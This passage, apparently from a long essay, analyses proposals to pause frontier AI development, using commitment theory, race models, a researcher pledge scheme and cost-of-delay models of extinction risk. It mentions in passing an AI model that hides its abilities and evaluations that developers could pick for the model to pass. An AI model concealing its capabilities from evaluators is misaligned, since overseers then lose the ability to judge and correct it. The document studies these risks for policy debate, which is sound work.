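Gan's result depends on his assumption that extra safety research reliably lowers the risk. If even well-funded research fails to solve alignment, a slower pace matters more than his figures suggest. Either way, a 51 percent chance of catastrophe would be a strong argument for a halt.

A cap on computing use is a better way to start a slowdown than a safety case, because it can begin before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. But it is little help in deciding when to end the slowdown, since records of computing use contain no evidence of whether alignment methods work. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters and wants companies to develop it during the slowdown. Once researchers know how to write a convincing safety case, it could become the condition for lifting the cap.

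### Who should set the pace

Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait on its own. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but after the November essay he revised that estimate to 85. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world must stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

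David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council and opposes Amodei's plan, also asked why companies need a law. Bolt (2026) reports his argument in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that they do not need the government's permission to slow down. Amodei answers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". That is a good reason to want a law, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and 60 to 90 for everyone. Anthropic probably chose the shorter period for itself because it would lose ground by waiting while rivals did not.

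Other critics don't trust the companies to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

In November, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen replied that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, since anyone can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

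The bills partly address Sacks's objection. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its annual audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Anthropic's draft sets a revenue threshold of $500 million. Few startups would therefore have to pay for the expensive checks. But the FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later substantial modification, so a small business that heavily adapted someone else's frontier model might still have to publish reports about it.

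The leaked draft suggests a different kind of capture. Hashim attributes the draft's weakness to Anthropic's wish to protect itself from a hostile administration, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that the company fears government action against itself more than a government too weak to restrain the whole industry. On that reading, Anthropic wanted to make its own models hard for the government to stop more than it wanted to burden small competitors.

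## Whether binding oneself in advance reduces the risk

Amodei wants a law to impose a waiting period because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. Anyone who promises to halt runs the same risk and also gives up the freedom to reconsider when the time comes. Losing that freedom is a disadvantage if they will know more by then, but it helps if they will also be more tempted to continue.

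### Why an early promise is easier

A developer gives up little by promising to stop at a point it may never reach. If it does get there, it will have lenders to repay, employees who own shares and a rival a few weeks behind, and each gives it a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign that it can safely continue.

An early promise can also persuade rivals to join, if the leader offers to stop at a certain point provided they stop there too. Each rival then has a reason to sign, because it would no longer have to chase the leader past that point. If the offer came later, after a rival had taken the lead, that rival would gain much less from it.

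Companies can agree on a standard of evidence more easily before they know which of them it will hurt. If four companies are equally likely to be the first to build a model that hides its abilities, each has a reason to choose a test that is fair both to the first company and to the other three. Once one company has built such a model, it will want a lenient test and the others will want a strict one.

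### A promise that no longer pays

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule. In one of their examples, a government announces that it will not build dams to protect a flood plain, because it wants nobody to live there. People expect the government to build the dams once there are houses to protect, so they move in, and the government builds the dams. Economists call a promise like this time-inconsistent, because it was part of the best plan when it was made, but keeping it is no longer the best choice when the time comes.

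A pledge to halt has the same weakness. Northgate, the imaginary company that would forfeit two billion dollars for breaking its pledge, would gain customers' trust and rivals' restraint worth three billion if people believed the pledge. There is a 20 percent chance that the trigger fires, and halting would then cost ten billion. The expected cost of keeping the pledge is therefore two billion, so it is worth making. But if the trigger fires, Northgate already has the three billion and would rather forfeit two billion than lose ten by halting. Customers and rivals can foresee this, so they never believe the pledge and Northgate never gets the three billion.

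If Northgate had to forfeit eleven billion dollars for breaking its promise, it would keep its word, people would believe it, and it would come out a billion dollars ahead on average. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain in a negotiation by giving up options. A company could do this by leaving a large enough bond with an outsider or by accepting a law it cannot repeal. Anthropic instead kept the power to rewrite its commitment to pause, and the governments that stopped nuclear testing in 1958 kept the power to resume it.

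Promises to resume work can fail in the same way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Each time the date arrives, people may decide "not today", and whoever is then in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that can choose the date freely.

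### When stopping alone lowers the risk

Even a promise that a company is certain to keep could do harm if a careless rival then built superintelligence first. A simple model shows when. Let the chance of catastrophe be 20 percent if the leading developer goes on, 30 percent if it stops and a rival builds superintelligence instead, and 5 percent if everyone stops until safety improves. If *q* is the chance that the rivals follow the leader, stopping produces a risk of

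5*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 − 25*q* percent.

This is below 20 percent only if *q* is more than 40 percent. In general, if the three risks are *g* (the leader goes on), *r* (a rival builds) and *s* (all stop), the leader should stop if

*q* > (*r* − *g*) / (*r* − *s*).

| Case | Leader goes on | Rival builds instead | All stop | Chance of following needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
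| Rival almost as careful | 20% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
| Rival far more reckless | 20% | 60% | 5% | 73% |
| Leader much safer | 10% | 30% | 5% | 80% |
| Leader nearly as dangerous as rival | 28% | 30% | 5% | 8% |
| A joint halt achieves little | 20% | 30% | 15% | 67% |

The answer depends heavily on how much safer the leader is than its rivals, and the leader is badly placed to judge this. If two companies each believe that their own risk is 20 percent and the other's is 30 percent, at least one of them is wrong. If they are equally careful, one company's stopping cannot raise the risk in this model, even if the other is unlikely to follow.

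More rivals make it harder to reach the 40 percent. If each follows with a probability of 80 percent, independently, four rivals will all follow 41 percent of the time and five only 33 percent. The model also assumes that a leader who stops loses the race. But a developer a year ahead could spend most of that year on safety and still finish first, which would lower *g* without letting a more careless developer win. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that leads are now only a few months long.

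The three risks in this model are fixed, but in reality competition affects how careful each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect. Each of *n* teams has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if the teams don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

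If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each reduces its safety until a further cut would add as much danger as it gains in chances of winning. The probability of disaster is then

1 − *μ* / (*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the risk completely. A high *μ* also lowers it, because a team then gains little by cutting corners when ability mostly decides the race.

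In the model, a company that drops out can make everyone safer. When five bitter rivals become four, the risk falls from 80 to 75 percent because the remaining teams have less reason to hurry. The worry that quitting helps reckless teams therefore applies only if the quitter was more careful than the others, and in this model all the teams behave alike.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that rivals' knowledge of each other's abilities can make disaster more likely. In their model, two bitter rivals with this knowledge produce a disaster 67 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, because the leader can see how close the other team is and cuts safety accordingly. This is a drawback of the inspections a joint halt would need. They build trust while the halt lasts, but if it collapses, the two sides resume the race knowing more about each other.

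### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Axios described the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, although both would prefer that neither did. A promise to cooperate doesn't change either player's best choice unless someone enforces it.

Carlsmith thinks this description may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could race to build superintelligence, and the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. In that case, a government that cares only about the kind of world that survives should hold back if it values a shared world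 at more than 50/90, or about 56 percent, of a world it dominates.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, and the one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. By the formula above, a country in Carlsmith's example lowers the risk of extinction by stopping if the other is more than 20 percent likely to stop too. A believable early promise can raise that probability, while a government that says its rival will obviously cheat may bring about the race it fears. Carlsmith adds that a player who does not believe in the danger may rush whatever the other does, so persuading governments that the risk is real may matter as much as any agreement.

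### Promises that bind once enough people join

A developer can avoid the danger of stopping alone by promising to stop only if its rivals do. In the race model, the risk is then 5 percent if they join and 20 percent if they don't, so the promise never raises the risk. But an offer may persuade fewer rivals than an actual halt. If the offer has a 20 percent chance of success, the average risk is 17 percent, and an unconditional halt would be safer only if it had more than a 52 percent chance of getting the rivals to stop.

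Everyone may still wait for someone else to go first. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed, so that nobody who signs early has to act alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this for individual researchers. Each would promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months, provided that at least N people at every leading laboratory in the world had promised the same.

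Signers could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. A secure website would check where they worked. Until enough had signed, it would keep their names secret and publish the number of signatures at each laboratory without identifying the laboratory. The plan starts with a survey of which values of N and K researchers would accept. The plan is modeled on the recent moratorium on mirror life, in which synthetic biologists agreed to stop working toward organisms built from mirror-image molecules because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

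The seven laboratories on the proposed list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring enough signatures at all seven makes the pledge hard to trigger. If each laboratory has an independent 80 percent chance of getting enough signatures, all seven will do so only 21 percent of the time. A rule that required five of the seven would be met 85 percent of the time, but two laboratories could then continue at full speed. One reader of the post estimated that the least trustworthy laboratories were two to five months behind the leader, so a one-year pause would need people from xAI.

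Keeping the pledge would also be harder on some signers than others. A foreign researcher who loses a job in the United States may have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, and researchers in China could face worse than dismissal. No one has a way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer finds out. The pledge is time-inconsistent, because on the day it takes effect, each signer would be better off staying while the others walked out. Publishing the names gives signers a reason to keep their word, though perhaps not one strong enough to risk a career for.

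The proposal could still produce useful information even if it never triggered a halt. A count of researchers ready to risk their jobs is better evidence of alarm than signatures on an open letter. But researchers' power to stop the work may not last. When the same reader suggested that progress might depend more on resources than on researchers, the reply was that laboratories still needed their researchers, but the opportunity might be closing.

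### Triggers that age and tests that nobody runs

A trigger written years in advance may measure the wrong thing by the time it is needed. For instance, as algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to catch. A trigger can also become too strict if researchers find that an ability they feared is harmless.

The best reply is to fix the procedure in advance but allow the thresholds to change. A pledge can specify who decides and what happens when the evidence is unclear, while letting outside experts update the tests. But a developer that can change the trigger for a halt could do so to avoid halting, so any change that loosens the trigger should require long notice. The drawback is that an outdated rule might delay the company unnecessarily.

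The expense of a halt also discourages companies from looking for danger. Suppose a test has a 30 percent chance of triggering a halt that would cost Northgate ten billion dollars. Running the test would cost the company three billion dollars on average, so it has a reason to postpone the test or choose one that the model will pass. Anthropic gave this conflict of interest as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

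A rule that halts work until the model passes reverses the incentive. Under this rule, skipping the test costs Northgate the full ten billion, so running it saves seven billion on average. The company would still prefer an easy test, so someone else has to choose the test and run it. This reply is convincing where good tests exist. Without them, the rule just halts the work, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much is lost by the delay.

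### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the 8 billion alive. If a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year halt must cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even for people alive today. The exact figure is a little lower because the superintelligence might not have been safe. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent, the break-even figure is about 0.6 points. Assuming that everyone would be saved favors moving quickly, since even a perfect cure takes time to reach everyone.

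Bostrom makes the strongest case that delay is costly. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. If people have 40 years left on average and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, then launching it now instead of never raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

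where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The figure comes from a choice between now and never, and Bostrom's more useful models let people wait while safety research reduces the danger. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and the yearly death rate would fall from *m* to *m*′ after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

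*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *m*′)],

or zero if this is negative. With a starting risk of 20 percent, people should launch at once if safety work removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year. They should wait about eight months if it removes 10 percent, two and a half years if it removes 50 percent, and 15 months if it removes 90 percent. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

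These results depend on Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which is one divided by 40. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high and uses 0.75 percent, though he has not fully worked out why the two rates differ. Part of the reason is probably that only 0.75 percent of people will die in the coming year, but the death rate of a fixed group rises as its members age. The lower rate suits a short halt, and the higher one is more reasonable for a halt of several decades.

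The advice depends heavily on the rate chosen. The table applies three rates to a starting risk of 20 percent. The third is Carlsmith's estimate of the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. For someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future, this risk is the harm of waiting, and the calculation assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove it.

| Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait if risk falls by a tenth each year | Longest halt worth accepting to cut the risk from 20% to 5% |
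|---|---|---|
| 2.5%: Bostrom's death rate | 8 months | 7 years |
| 0.75%: Carlsmith's death rate | 11 years | 23 years |
| 0.1%: other existential risks | 29 years | 170 years |

Nobody could keep a halt going for 170 years, and the risk from other causes would not stay constant for that long. But the table shows how much the result depends on whether future generations count. A year's delay means the deaths of many living people who would otherwise have lived, while people born in later centuries lose almost nothing from the delay but would never be born if superintelligence killed their ancestors. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out, and he cautions in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full answer would have to consider other important factors. Carlsmith calls it a glaring omission to ignore future people when the whole future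 of humanity is at risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

Taking the future into account does not require zero risk, though. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against the danger of waiting, from the perspective of humanity as a whole, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could become rational to take. People who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

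### Growth, long lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published as a journal article in 2024, the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but may kill everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If the AI has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year, the yearly loss is 1% × 6 = 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should keep using it. At a 2 percent chance, the loss is 12 percent, and they should switch it off immediately.

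As people get richer, they value their lives more highly, and at some point the gamble stops being worthwhile. How soon depends on how quickly the value of extra money declines. If it declines slowly (logarithmic utility, in economists' terms), people should run the AI with a 1 percent annual risk of extinction for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it declines faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent.

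In another version of the model, people decide once whether to accept the AI, and those who value extra money less should accept a risk of about 5 percent. If the AI would also double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept a risk of 29 percent.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can make people either more or less cautious. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because an endless future is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result assumes that superintelligence must be built now or never. If people can build a safer version ten years later, nearly all future generations still get their long lives, so they have little reason to want the risk taken today. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research and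 the option of delay. In a follow-up essay, *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The two are the same for a person who cares only about their own survival. Most people probably consider extinction worse, which is a reason to accept less risk than either model justifies.

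Bostrom's last model, the one most relevant to conditional promises, assumes that decision-makers do not know how dangerous their system is. They keep improving and testing it, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. They do better by launching after repeated passes and waiting after failures than by setting any fixed launch date. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. That is the reason for binding them in advance, whether the results favor launching or stopping. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means moving quickly until the dangerous system exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years, when researchers can study the system itself.

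### Could a pause make things worse?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 debate that a pause would increase the danger in three ways. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models. Chips would keep improving, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. AI research would also continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules.

Belrose noted that alignment researchers had no generally capable models to study before 2020 and produced mostly theory that aged badly. That was a good objection to stopping at GPT-4, but it is much weaker against a halt that begins now, as long as researchers may keep studying existing models, which can carry out alignment experiments.

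The second argument is that computing power would keep getting cheaper during a halt. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same budget buys 16 times as much computation after a decade and 256 times as much after two. Developers who could use all of it at once might build something dangerous before anyone had studied the steps in between. Raising the limit gradually would prevent this, but Belrose doubts that politicians would manage a careful schedule. The problem would be small after a halt of a year or two, since the same budget would buy only about 1.3 to 1.7 times as much computation.

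The third argument, the race model's 30 percent figure, is the strongest of the three against a halt in one country. Karnofsky accepts it in part. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would be good. Belrose opposes even a worldwide pause, because a government strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny.

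Carlsmith shares several of these worries and still favors restraint. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilization would delay superintelligence by at least several years. In the real world, he worries most that an international halt could concentrate power in a few hands and that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where the government can approve or reject projects without building AI itself. He wants societies to build "the brakes" now, so that they can stop if the evidence warrants it, and to keep working on alignment in the meantime. He also accepts that the costs of restraint could come to outweigh its benefits while a significant risk of misalignment remains, so his position falls short of a promise to stop whatever the cost.

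A halt intended to be temporary might also never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett points to human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes, where it is unclear whether governments will ever lift their bans. He sees a considerable chance that a pause on AI would also last indefinitely. Bostrom considers this risk greatest under a strict worldwide agreement, because development could not continue in any country.

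In November 2026 some critics added a financial version of this argument, that a pause would permanently end investment in AI. Investors have paid for data centers because they expect better models to earn the money back soon. If a halt removes that prospect for an unknown period, they may sell, and the industry might be unable to raise that much money again.

This may well be true of some companies, but it is hard to believe of the technology as a whole. Companies could still sell their existing models during a halt on new ones, and if superintelligence is worth as much as its developers say, investors should return when it can be built safely. The financial argument also conflicts with Belrose's second argument, because if investment collapses, far fewer chips will accumulate during the halt and AI will be less likely to leap forward when it ends. Investors would be most likely to leave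 for good if they could not estimate when work might resume, so a clear condition for ending the halt would reduce the danger more than a promise that it will be short.
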